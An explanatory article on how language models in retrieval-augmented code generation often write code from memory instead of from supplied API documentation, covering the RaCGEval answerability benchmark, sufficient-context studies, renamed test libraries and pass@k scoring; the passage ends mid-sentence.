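# Code written from memory when documentation is supplied: how language models bypass documents and how verifiers misjudge the result

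## Documents, memory and what it means for code to be grounded

Large language models learn from very large collections of text and source code, and they can write working software from a description in ordinary English. Most of this software uses libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A program calls a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions the library offers, with their names, parameters and behaviour. A program that uses a wrong name, or passes a function something it does not accept, usually crashes, so the model has to get these details right. It can recall them from its training or read them in documentation supplied to it.

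*Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can produce without any document in its prompt. The term refers to the model's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, not to the parameters of a function. To make the idea measurable, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, split a prompt into a context and a query. They define a model's parametric knowledge as whatever it outputs, right or wrong, when it receives the query alone.

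A model can also draw on *contextual knowledge*, which is information supplied in the prompt, such as a page of API documentation. A programmer can paste the page in by hand, or software can fetch it. In *retrieval-augmented code generation*, a search component called a retriever ranks a collection of documents by how well they match the request and puts the best few into the prompt, and the model then writes the code. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a system for writing and repairing deep learning programs, divides existing methods into those that fetch API documentation and those that fetch existing code. Documentation matters most for libraries that are new, rare or private to one company, because the model may have learned little about them in training. Even with the fetched material in the prompt, the model may still write the code from memory, and that code may well work.

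### One task and three pages

Suppose a programmer has a table of numbers in pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and wants to replace each number with its character count, so that 2.12 becomes 4. The installed version of pandas is 3.0.

The documentation page for a library function usually gives the function's name, its signature (the form a call must take), a description, the parameters, related functions and examples (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*). The pandas page for `DataFrame.map` has all of these, and one of its examples, `df.map(lambda x: len(str(x)))`, is the complete solution to the task.

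The function was called `applymap` until version 2.1.0, when the developers renamed it and deprecated the old name, meaning that they advised against using it and planned to remove it. They removed it in version 3.0.0, released on 21 January 2026 (pandas, *What's new in 3.0.0*, 2026). An older pandas page still shows the same worked example under the old name, and code copied from it crashes in version 3.0.0. A third pandas page covers `drop_duplicates`, which removes repeated rows and does not help here.

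Researchers who build retrieval tests would mark the `map` page as the *gold document*, the one that contains what a model needs to solve the task. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) call these canonical documents in *CODERAG-BENCH*. For tasks that use Python libraries, they extracted the library functions from each reference solution automatically, matched them to documentation entries, and checked the matches by hand. The label therefore depends on the reference solution. A programmer could also process the table column by column with `DataFrame.apply` and `Series.map`, and the pages for those two functions would then be sufficient even though no annotator had marked them.

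A *verifier* is a model or program that decides whether to accept a request or an answer. It can check requests before they reach the code generator and reject those that the documents cannot support. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement with a benchmark called RaCGEval. A stricter verifier lowers *coverage*, the share of requests that the system attempts.

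### Three questions

Whether the documents suffice depends only on the request and the documents, so one can answer this before any model writes code. The property is usually called *answerability*, meaning that the request can be fulfilled from the supplied documents alone. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser test for ordinary questions, in which a context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. The old `applymap` page passes the looser test but fails the stricter one, because the plausible answer it supports crashes on pandas 3.0. Since code can be run to check whether it works, the stricter sense seems better, and "suffice" has that sense below.

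Whether the code is correct depends on the code and on the installed version of the library. The standard check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

*Grounded* code depends on the supplied documents for its content, so changing the documents would change the code. *Ungrounded* code comes from the model's parametric knowledge, whether it is right or wrong. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar causal definition for the citations that a model attaches to its statements. A citation is faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

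Not everyone includes the causal condition. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a project on answering from specialist documents in Greek, scores an answer as faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it. Its evaluation separates faithfulness from correctness because a model can be "correct but ungrounded" or "faithful but wrong". This separation is sound, but checking for support catches remembered answers only when the documents lack the fact. If the `map` page is in the prompt and the model writes `df.map` from memory, the page fully supports the code even though the model didn't use it.

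None of the three answers fixes the others. The pandas task can fill every combination:

| | The model relied on the page | The model did not rely on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Page suffices, code correct | `map` page supplied; the model copies the `df.map` example | `map` page supplied; the model writes `df.map` as it would have done anyway |
| Page suffices, code wrong | `map` page supplied; the model imitates another example there, `df.map(round, ndigits=1)`, and writes `df.map(len)`, which crashes on numbers | `map` page supplied; the model writes `df.applymap` from memory, which crashes |
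| Page does not suffice, code correct | Old `applymap` page supplied; the model adapts its example but puts in the new name from memory | **`drop_duplicates` page supplied; the model writes `df.map` from memory** |
| Page does not suffice, code wrong | Old `applymap` page supplied; the model copies it, and the code crashes | `drop_duplicates` page supplied; the model writes `df.applymap` from memory, which crashes |

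The bold cell holds correct code that the supplied documents do not support. This code is useful to the programmer but makes the system harder to measure. A verifier that rightly judged the page useless would have blocked working code, and an evaluation based only on test results would credit the retriever even though it contributed nothing. The code can also stop working when the library changes. Before the release of pandas 3.0.0, a model that wrote `df.applymap` from memory beside an irrelevant page belonged in the bold cell. After an upgrade, the same output belongs in the cell below it.

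There is direct evidence from outside programming that many cases fall in the bold cell. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with two contexts, one sufficient and the other minimally edited to remove the key information. A model should answer with the first and decline with the second. Most of the 39 models they tested erred towards answering. They call the probability of a correct answer on the insufficient context "internal knowledge leakage", and they attribute part of the unwanted answering to it. This measure slightly overstates leakage because it also counts lucky guesses. The paired design is still an improvement on comparing easy questions that have good documents with hard questions that have bad ones.

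### Why correct code does not reveal its source

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from memory and then found a document to support it, which they call post-rationalization. The output, including the citation, is identical in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

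Code has the same problem, because `df.map(lambda x: len(str(x)))` is the same string whether the model copied it from the documentation or produced it from training. Even a word-for-word match with the documentation proves little for a library as common as pandas. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than five million code files on GitHub import it. Checking the model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but a correct answer can hide an unfaithful step. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In some of them, the model had used a remembered fact that happened to agree with the expected answer.

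To learn about reliance, then, one has to intervene or look somewhere other than the finished code. Researchers have five main ways of doing so:

- Remove the document and see whether the model still succeeds, as Wang and colleagues do by running tasks once with no documents and once with the gold ones.
- Alter the document, for instance by changing a function's name, and see whether the code changes with it (telling a model that a function is deprecated, as Bae and colleagues do, is a relative of this test).
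- Use a library that the model cannot know, such as the one Zan and colleagues made by disguising pandas as "monkey", where `DataFrame.isin` becomes `KnowledgeFrame.iscontain`.
- Monitor the calls as the program runs, as Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, do to confirm that a passing solution really invoked the function under test.
- Read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, from which Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an answer follows memory or the prompt.

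The study by Chen and colleagues applies the first two tests to pandas and four less common libraries (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy), using four models of the time. Each task gave some lines of code and an expected output, and the model had to fill in the missing call. Without documentation, the models solved on average 56% of the pandas tasks and 18% to 41% of the tasks for the other libraries. With the right page in the prompt, the pandas figure rose to 91%. A typical model therefore did not need the page for more than half of the pandas tasks. Removing the page cannot show whether a model uses it when it is supplied, because a model that can write the call from memory may still take it from the page.

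Altering the documents comes closer to showing whether a model relies on them or on memory. The researchers added a false prefix, `func_`, to the function names in the pages' example code, so that a model which copied the example would call a function that does not exist. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate fell by 37% on the less common libraries and by 1% on pandas. The model could have found the true names in the descriptions on the same pages, but this was also true for the less common libraries, where it went wrong far more often. The model's familiarity with pandas most likely explains the difference.

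GPT-4o-mini may still have used the pandas pages, because its pass rate on pandas dropped by 44% when the researchers deleted all the example code. Part of that drop is an artefact, since the retriever also found the right page less often without the examples, and the tasks came from those examples. Even so, the two results together suggest that a model can rely on a document only in part. For example, a single line of code can take a function's name from memory and its arguments from the page.

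The remaining tests also have gaps. A disguised library hides the names but still behaves like pandas, so a model can use what it knows about how pandas behaves. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with Ivy, whose functions mirror those of the popular libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Deleting the examples did less damage with Ivy than with the other three libraries. A call monitor shows which function ran but not where the model got the function's name. A classifier trained on activations can be wrong, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give.

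### Scoring repeated attempts

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single run says little about how reliably it recalls a function. The usual score is *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to compute it. Generate n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

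pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose that n is 20 and that 5 of the 20 programs pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 25%, and pass@10 is 1 − C(15, 10) / C(20, 10), which is 1 − 3,003 / 184,756, or about 98%. Both scores are for the same model, which gets the task wrong three times out of four.

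Chen, Tworek and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k programs. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure may be the relevant one where tests exist and it is practical to generate many programs, but a programmer who asks for one line of pandas has no such oracle.

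The measured benefit of a document can depend heavily on k. In the character-counting task, a model without any page might write `df.map` in 5 of 20 attempts and the defunct `df.applymap` in the other 15, but succeed in all 20 with the `map` page. The page would then raise the score from 25% to 100% at k = 1, but only from about 98% to 100% at k = 10, where the documentation would look almost worthless. Kim and colleagues score their generated code at k = 10, whereas Wang and colleagues report pass@1, as do Liu and colleagues.

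## RaCGEval, a verifier that looks only at the supplied documents

Developers who are new to a library often ask for things it cannot do. Kim and colleagues work at Nota, which makes NetsPresso, a platform for compressing deep learning models and preparing them for particular hardware. In their example, a user asks for code that builds a web page with the NetsPresso API. NetsPresso has no functions for this, but a language model with the NetsPresso documentation in its prompt wrote plausible code anyway.

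The verifier was meant to stop such requests before the model wrote any code. Many methods for detecting made-up answers need at least one finished answer to examine, and some sample a large number to see whether they agree. Generating these answers takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. Checking only the request and the documents would take less computing time, and the user could rephrase the request straight away.

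RaCGEval, released in November 2024, is a benchmark for testing verifiers that look only at the supplied documents. Each of its 1,016 samples contains a request and descriptions of three functions, and the verifier must choose one of three labels. A request is *answerable* if the descriptions cover everything it asks for, *partially answerable* if they cover only some of it, and *unanswerable* if they cover none of it. The benchmark includes the middle label because one request often contains several tasks.

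The task is to decide whether correct code can be written "solely from the information provided in the input prompts". Nobody can apply this literally, because a page about one function does not explain the rest of Python. The annotators must have assumed general programming skill and judged whether the descriptions supplied everything specific to the library.

Even that looser standard is hard to apply. The benchmark's public repository, Nota-NetsPresso's *RaCG-eval*, shows one full sample, labelled "answerable", in which the user wants to compress a custom model, retrain it and measure its latency. The reference solution loads the user's model for retraining with a function called `set_fx_model`, which none of the three supplied descriptions mentions. The description of the training function only shows how to choose a model by name from a list of seven. "Partially answerable" looks like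 the better label. Kim and colleagues wrote the NetsPresso samples in consultation with the API's developers, who may have missed the gap because they already knew the function. A single sample can't show how common such slips are.

### How a request becomes unanswerable

The samples come from NetsPresso and three other libraries. TorchData loads and prepares data for training models, BeatNum is a renamed version of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and Monkey is a renamed version of pandas. Zan, Chen and colleagues had already written programming problems for these last three in *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022). Kim and colleagues chose libraries that were unlikely to appear in most models' training data, so that a verifier would have to judge from the descriptions. In the repository, they go further and call the evaluation "independent of the prior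 knowledge" of the models.

Every sample began as an answerable request, with its gold functions among the three descriptions. To create the other two kinds, the team changed either the descriptions or the request. They measured how similar two texts were with CodeT5+, a model that turns text and code into lists of numbers for comparison. A score of at least 0.8 counted as related and a score below 0.1 as unrelated. They then used three methods:

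- Replace gold functions with other functions that score at least 0.8 against the request but do not help with it. Replacing all of them makes the request unanswerable, and replacing some makes it partially answerable.
- Join a second request about the same library to the original one. The two requests must score at least 0.8 against each other, but the new one must score below 0.1 against the gold functions. The result is partially answerable.
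- Swap the request for one from a different dataset that scores below 0.1 against the gold functions, which makes the sample unanswerable.

These methods produce samples that vary widely in difficulty. A verifier can easily reject a question about tables when all three descriptions are about compressing neural networks. It is much harder to detect that a function does the wrong thing when it comes from the right library and its description is close to the request.

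The similarity score can also be misleading. Suppose a request asks for repeated rows to be removed from a pandas table, and the `drop_duplicates` page is swapped for the page on `duplicated`, which marks repeated rows. The swap is supposed to make the request unanswerable, but the new page is enough, because a program can mark the repeated rows and keep only the others.

Kim and colleagues anticipated this problem and had people check the labels. Four programming experts labelled the samples individually and then discussed the ones on which they disagreed. Two more experts labelled the samples without seeing the earlier labels. The team then compared the three resulting sets (the agreed one and the two new ones) using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

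κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of sets, and Pₑ is the rate that random labelling in the same proportions would give. The result was 0.74, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. With the benchmark's label proportions, Pₑ is about 0.37, so two sets of labels agreed on roughly 84% of the samples. This shows roughly how well a careful person does on the task.

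The finished benchmark has 283 answerable, 241 partially answerable and 492 unanswerable samples. The paper and the repository differ on which counts belong to BeatNum and which to Monkey, but their totals are the same.

### How accurate the verifiers were

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B as verifiers, first *zero-shot*, with an instruction but no examples or further training. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma, training them further on examples of the task.

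To build a labelled training set, the team took questions about Python and their solutions from CoNaLa, a collection drawn from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and added the standard Python documentation for the functions in each solution. They then used the same three methods to turn some of these into negative samples. The training set had 2,192 answerable, 2,191 unanswerable and 2,185 partially answerable requests. The fine-tuned models learned to output A, U or P, and the team took the letter with the highest likelihood as the verdict.

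In a further experiment, they put three labelled examples from the same library into the prompt, one for each label. This is called in-context learning, because the model receives the examples in its prompt and its parameters stay the same. The paper plots the results, and the repository gives the figures for the fine-tuned models:

| Label accuracy | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
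| Zero-shot | 31.2% | 33.0% | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned | not tested | 36.5% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with three examples in the prompt | not tested | 53.7% | 55.8% |

In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues describe 46.7% as the best zero-shot accuracy. In their results table, that figure is for the fine-tuned Gemma, and the best zero-shot result is 36.9%.

The paper compares the zero-shot scores with random guessing among three labels, which would be right a third of the time. Always answering "unanswerable" is a more demanding baseline. The paper does not give this baseline, but the label counts show that it would be right on 492 of the 1,016 samples, or 48.4%. None of the zero-shot models reached this score, and neither did the fine-tuned models without examples in the prompt.

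The fine-tuned Gemma can still be more useful than a program that always answers "unanswerable", which has no value as a filter because it never lets a request through. The training set had nearly equal numbers of each label, so the models had no way to learn that unanswerable requests would be more common in the test. Plain accuracy also penalises a verifier for confusing "partially answerable" with "unanswerable", although the system rejects the request in both cases. Still, 46.7% is weak evidence that a verifier can do the task, and even 55.8% is far below the agreement between the human annotators.

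The examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and by 9 points for the fine-tuned Gemma. Kim and colleagues conclude that a verifier benefits more from information about the library than from practice at the task. But three random examples can describe only a few of a library's functions. They also show the verifier how strictly the annotators applied the labels, which may account for some of the gain. The paper does not report a test with examples from a different library, which could separate the two explanations.

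All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The problem with the labels will remain even with better models, and it may get worse as models remember more libraries.

### Correct labels and working code

A system uses a verifier to raise the share of its answers that work, so Kim and colleagues also measured how verifiers affected the generated code. Llama 3 8B generated code only for the requests that a verifier had accepted as answerable. The researchers made each verifier stricter or more lenient by changing how probable the "answerable" verdict had to be for a request to be accepted. A strict verifier accepts few requests, and those should be easier to fulfil. The researchers plotted pass@10 against coverage for each verifier and compared the areas under the curves.

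The fine-tuned Llama 3 with examples in the prompt achieved the best trade-off, although Gemma with the same treatment labeled requests more accurately. The generator was also a Llama 3 8B. The judgments of a verifier built from the same model might partly reflect which requests that model can handle, but the study did not test this.

Kim and colleagues report that more accurate verifiers generally led to better code, but that the most accurate one did not always give the best pass@10. In their limitations section, they attribute this to the labels, which do not reflect that the generator remembers enough from training to write correct code for some requests without the gold documents. They leave the problem to future work and do not say how many requests it affects.

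This can happen because RaCGEval's negative samples replace a gold function's description but leave the request and the required program behaviour unchanged. A generator that learned the missing function in training can therefore still succeed. Scoring at k = 10 makes this more likely, since only one of ten attempts needs to use the right call.

An invented example shows how a less accurate verifier can be more useful. Suppose a system receives 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable requests. Its generator can solve 60 of the answerable requests and, from memory, 30 of the unanswerable ones. Verifier A labels all 200 correctly. Verifier B wrongly rejects 20 answerable requests and wrongly accepts 20 unanswerable ones. Most of B's mistakes are harmless or helpful, because the generator could have solved only 5 of the 20 answerable requests that B rejects, and it solves 18 of the 20 unanswerable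 ones that B accepts. The last column shows an ideal verifier, which accepts exactly the requests that the generator can solve.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Ideal predictor of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable requests accepted (solved) | 100 (60) | 80 (55) | 60 (60) |
| Unanswerable requests accepted (solved) | 0 (0) | 20 (18) | 30 (30) |
| Label accuracy | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% | 45% |
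| Accepted requests solved | 60% | 73% | 100% |

A and B have the same coverage, but B's users get 73 working programs and A's get 60. B could do this by favouring requests for common functions, which the generator is likely to remember. The ideal predictor has the lowest label accuracy of the three, so it would rank last on a benchmark like RaCGEval.

More generally, let a be the share of accepted requests that are answerable, s the share of those that the generator solves, and m the share of accepted unanswerable requests that it solves from memory. Then

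success rate = a × s + (1 − a) × m

For B this is 0.8 × 0.6875 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.73. Accepting a larger proportion of answerable requests improves the result only if s is greater than m. It usually will be, since documents help, but a verifier that chooses its exceptions well can make m greater than s.

The assumption that the generator fails on 40 of the 100 answerable requests is realistic. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models every API document that each task required. The models solved between 45% and 56% of the tasks for ndonnx, a library for numerical arrays. One failed program called `len` on an ndonnx array, which does not support it, and used a function named `average`, which ndonnx does not have. Both work in NumPy, and the model may well have carried them over from there. So writing from memory can also cause errors when the documents contain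 everything the model needs.

### When a document-only label is the right one

RaCGEval's labels record whether the documents suffice, so none of this makes them wrong. For some purposes, that question matters more than whether the code will run.

One such purpose is traceability, since a team may want to check every library call against a page it has approved. Verifier B accepts 20 requests for which no adequate page is in the prompt. Eighteen of the resulting programs work today, but a reviewer would have to look elsewhere to find out why, and a library upgrade could break them without any change to the supplied pages. Verifier A avoids this by ensuring that a sufficient page was available, but the generator may still have ignored that page and written the code from memory.

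If a company has never published its library's code or documentation, the generator has almost nothing to remember, and the number of unanswerable requests it solves falls from 30 in the example to about zero. Verifier A then accepts all 60 requests that the generator can solve, and no other verifier with the same coverage can do better. Deciding by the label now gives the same result as deciding by whether the code works, except on answerable requests where the generator fails anyway.

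Document-only labels also stay valid when a company replaces its generator, whereas labels based on the generator's success need new test runs for each model. Joren and colleagues' automatic rater for sufficient context has the same advantage because it also judges only the question and the text.

For public libraries, it would be sensible to keep the document-only label and add a second one that records whether the particular generator solves the task without documents. This takes one extra run per sample and would show how much of the gap between label accuracy and working code comes from memory, and how much from answerable requests that the generator gets wrong.

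### Do renamed libraries keep memory out?

Kim and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by choosing libraries that models did not know. If this had worked, the generator could not have solved requests without the gold documents, so their admission suggests that it worked only in part. The history of the three borrowed test sets helps explain why.

Zan and colleagues made Monkey and BeatNum by manually replacing the names in existing pandas and NumPy problems and paraphrasing the function descriptions, so that no model could have seen the new text. The changes worked at first. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 18.9% of the pandas problems at pass@1 but only 1.5% of the same problems in their Monkey version. Even with the gold functions in the prompt, it solved only 3.6%.

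The disguise changes only the names, and some of the new ones are easy to guess. A later paper by Zan and colleagues lists many of the replacements, including `ifnull` for `isnull`, `unioner` for `merge` and `get_min` for `min`. A model that knows pandas might write `get_min` without having seen it.

Another weakness of BeatNum is that removing the gold function from the prompt may change very little. In 2022, Codex solved 17.5% of the BeatNum problems at pass@10 with no function descriptions, against 23.8% with the right ones. Zan and colleagues found that the main difficulty lies in numerical expressions such as `a[:, None]+b*2`, not in calling the right functions. Such an expression contains no renamed function, so any model that has learned NumPy can write it, whatever descriptions the prompt contains. Zan and colleagues also acknowledged that their two imitation libraries might threaten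 a fair evaluation.

TorchData is a real library, but they counted it as private because it came out after October 2021, when their base model's training data ended, and they found no code on GitHub that used it. Supplying its documentation raised Codex's pass@1 from 7.2% to 25.0%. A library that is private only because it is new does not stay private, however. *ToolCoder* (2023), a project that taught models to search for API functions, already classed TorchData as public, though its own base model had not seen it. It also treated Monkey and BeatNum as unseen.

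By 2024 these assumptions were out of date. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *EVOR*, ran two newer models on the three test sets without any documentation:

| Solved without documentation | Monkey | BeatNum | TorchData |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.6% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 80.2% | 70.3% | 54.0% |

Su and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama had trained on the test sets, which had been on GitHub since 2022. This is the most natural explanation for a score of 80% on a library with invented names. If they are right, the models had learned the invented names as well as the real ones. Llama 3, the generator in the RaCGEval study, came from the same company as CodeLlama and was released later, so it may have trained on the same test sets. NetsPresso was also partly public, since one of its function descriptions links to a NetsPresso repository on GitHub. It is probably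 still the best control of the four, because far less code uses it.

Changing the structure of a library as well as its names seems to work better. Su and colleagues modified SciPy and TensorFlow, widely used libraries for scientific computing and machine learning, by merging functions and creating new types of object. In SciPy, for instance, they combined two interpolation functions into one with an extra argument. Without documentation, the two models they tested solved between 11% and 18% of the tasks for the modified libraries. The tasks differ from those for Monkey and BeatNum, so the deeper changes may not explain the whole difference. And since the modified libraries were never released, a model that solves 18% of the tasks without documentation is still drawing on something it learned elsewhere.

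Newer benchmarks for private libraries have the same problem. Besides ndonnx, Li and colleagues tested tasks for Numba, which compiles Python code and can run it on graphics processors. They measured each model with no API documents and with all the required ones:

| Pass@1 without documents → with all required documents | ndonnx tasks | Numba tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 12.2% → 44.8% | 26.1% → 27.4% |
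| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% → 51.5% | 52.9% → 53.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9% → 56.2% | 52.4% → 56.7% |

On the Numba tasks, the documents made almost no difference. Li and colleagues found that the requests and starter code already contained strong hints about programming for graphics processors, so the larger models could solve many tasks from general knowledge. A document-only verifier would reject every Numba request that came without its documents, but Qwen3 would have solved about half of them, and about a quarter of the ndonnx requests rejected for the same reason.

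Whether a library is private thus depends on the model and the date, and can't be determined from the library's name. The most direct check is to run the generator without documents. NovelAPIBench uses a related idea to choose tasks, selecting them based on the model's own failures.

Another option is to ask for something that does not exist, so that no memory of it can be correct. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 coding requests that nobody can fulfil. Some name a package that no one has published, and others ask for an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. They added 91 similar requests that do have solutions. Across 17 open-weight models, 54% of the responses to the impossible requests contained code or claims based on something that does not exist or cannot be true, and 31% were refusals. The models almost never refused wrongly, with 1 refusal in 1,547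 responses to the solvable requests.

Larger models made up fewer answers, but the improvement was much greater for theoretical impossibilities than for invented software. From the smallest models to the largest, the rate of made-up answers fell from 84% to 32% for requests that were impossible in theory, and from 88% to 61% for plausible-sounding packages and features that did not exist. When a user asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent JavaScript package, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. An attacker could register a malicious package under that name, and anyone who then ran the command would install it.

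Dasu and colleagues' results show that a generator often fails to turn down such requests by itself. They supplied no documentation, so their results do not show how well a verifier would perform. A verifier that required a documentation page could reasonably reject the request for `dotenv-vault-lite`, because there is no such page to retrieve.

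## Sufficient context: correct answers that the documents do not support

Kim and colleagues noticed that a generator can fulfil requests its documents do not cover, but they did not count how often this happens. Joren and colleagues, most of them at Google, counted it for ordinary questions rather than for code. They posted their study in November 2024, the same month as RaCGEval, and revised it in 2025. They gave models questions with retrieved passages, sorted the passages by whether they were enough to answer the question, and compared the models' performance across the two groups.

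### Sufficiency and entailment

A context is sufficient, in their looser sense, if it supports a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The reader may combine stated facts but may not invent connections between them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

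An older test, *entailment*, checks whether the context establishes a known reference answer. A context that entails an answer is also sufficient, but the reverse does not hold, because the passages may clearly support one answer while the reference answer is out of date or about another person with the same name. Checking sufficiency requires no reference answer, so a system can do it while a user is waiting.

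To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues used an *autorater*, a language model that labels examples. The autorater lists the smaller questions the answer depends on, tries to answer them from the passages and judges whether the passages are sufficient. On 115 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time with one worked example in its prompt and 87% without it. An entailment model was right 83% of the time, even though it had the reference answer. Searching the passages for the reference answer scored 81%.

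These scores depend on people agreeing on what "sufficient" means. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes a more elaborate way to judge sufficiency, which beat simpler methods on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The method did much worse than a plain autorater on two other benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the subjective definition of sufficiency.

### How often the models were right anyway

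The main experiment used three sets of questions. FreshQA covers facts that change over time, Musique contains questions that require two to four linked facts, and HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. The autorater rated the context insufficient for about a quarter of the FreshQA questions and more than half of the Musique and HotpotQA questions. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer.

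| Correct with sufficient / insufficient context | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% / 41% | 83% / 50% | 68% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 44% | 83% / 61% | 72% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% / 33% | 74% / 40% | 67% / 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28% / 7% | 23% / 10% | 64% / 38% |

Joren and colleagues report that the best models were correct 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Gemma, the smallest of the four models, usually scored well below that range.

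The autorater could inflate the figures by missing support that the context does contain. Its precision and recall on the hand-labelled cases imply that about 4 of the 53 contexts it called insufficient were really sufficient. That error rate could explain only a small part of the result. When human annotators supplied the labels, though, the models were right on only 8–23% of the insufficient cases. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because there were only 52 of these cases and the researchers had chosen difficult ones. Correct answers without support do occur, but their frequency is less certain than the headline range suggests.

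### Eight explanations, and only one of them is plain recall

Memory may not explain all of these answers. Joren and colleagues read through examples and found eight explanations, which fall into four groups. The last column gives a comparable case in programming.

| Group | Explanation | Example | Comparable case in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Yes/no question | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? | An argument must be `True` or `False` |
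| Guess | Few possible answers | Which of two bands has more members? | An argument must be `axis=0` or `axis=1` |
| Guess | Ambiguous question | Who is married to a cast member of a film with a large cast? | "Sort the table", with no column named |
| Partial help | Missing link | The passages cover a Mickey Mouse game and the voice of Mickey, but do not connect the two | The page describes a method of one kind of object, and the model infers that a related kind has it too |
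| Partial help | Missing fact | The passages name a film's actresses but not their roles in a television series | The page describes the function but not the values that one argument accepts |
| Recall | Known without passages | The model also answers correctly with no passages | The model writes `df.map` beside the `drop_duplicates` page |
| Labelling | Too many steps | The reader must cross-check lists of cycling races and winners, year by year | The pages contain every call, but the program has to combine many of them |
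| Labelling | Rater error | The autorater or the answer checker made a mistake | An annotator overlooks a second function that would do the job |

"Too many steps" arguably belongs with the labelling problems, because the passages contain all the facts and a careful enough reader could work out the answer.

The researchers did not count how many answers belong to each type. They believe recall explains most of the answers. But they report that many correct answers remain after they remove every question the model can answer *closed-book* (with no passages), and these need another explanation.

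Removing closed-book successes does not remove everything the model knows, so some of the remaining answers may still come from memory. A model may decline a question when it has no passages but attempt it when it has some, even if they do not contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without passages and 52% with them.

A cleaner test uses facts that no model could have learned. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, generated logs of made-up devices that switch between channels, cut the logs short and asked about the devices' state at a given time. To prove that a shortened log was insufficient, they constructed a second full log that was identical once shortened but led to a different answer. They told the models to reply "undetermined" in such cases.

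Qwen3-32B matched the answer from the full log in 87 of 203 provably insufficient cases (43%) and replied "undetermined" in only 7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched it in 85 and declined to answer in 21. These matches cannot have come from memory of the devices. If the visible part of a log ends with a device on channel A, "channel A" is a reasonable guess, and it is right whenever nothing relevant happens later. Both models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they may do better with it on. The experiment still shows that a model can often be right when neither the supplied text nor its memory supports the answer.

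Knowledge of similar things can also make a guess more likely to be correct. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on features that Minecraft gained after the cut-off date of the supplied documents. One kind of question asks whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A model that assumes the old rule carries over may be right, but neither its training nor the documents establish the answer. Similarly, a programmer might guess that a new table library has a `groupby` function because pandas has one.

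DeclineCraft counts a request as unanswerable only if the documents and the model's memory *together* cannot support an answer. This label is more useful than one based on the documents alone because it is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends on the model.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead treat the sufficiency label as one of two signals about whether an answer is likely to be wrong. They call the method *selective generation*, and it works as follows:

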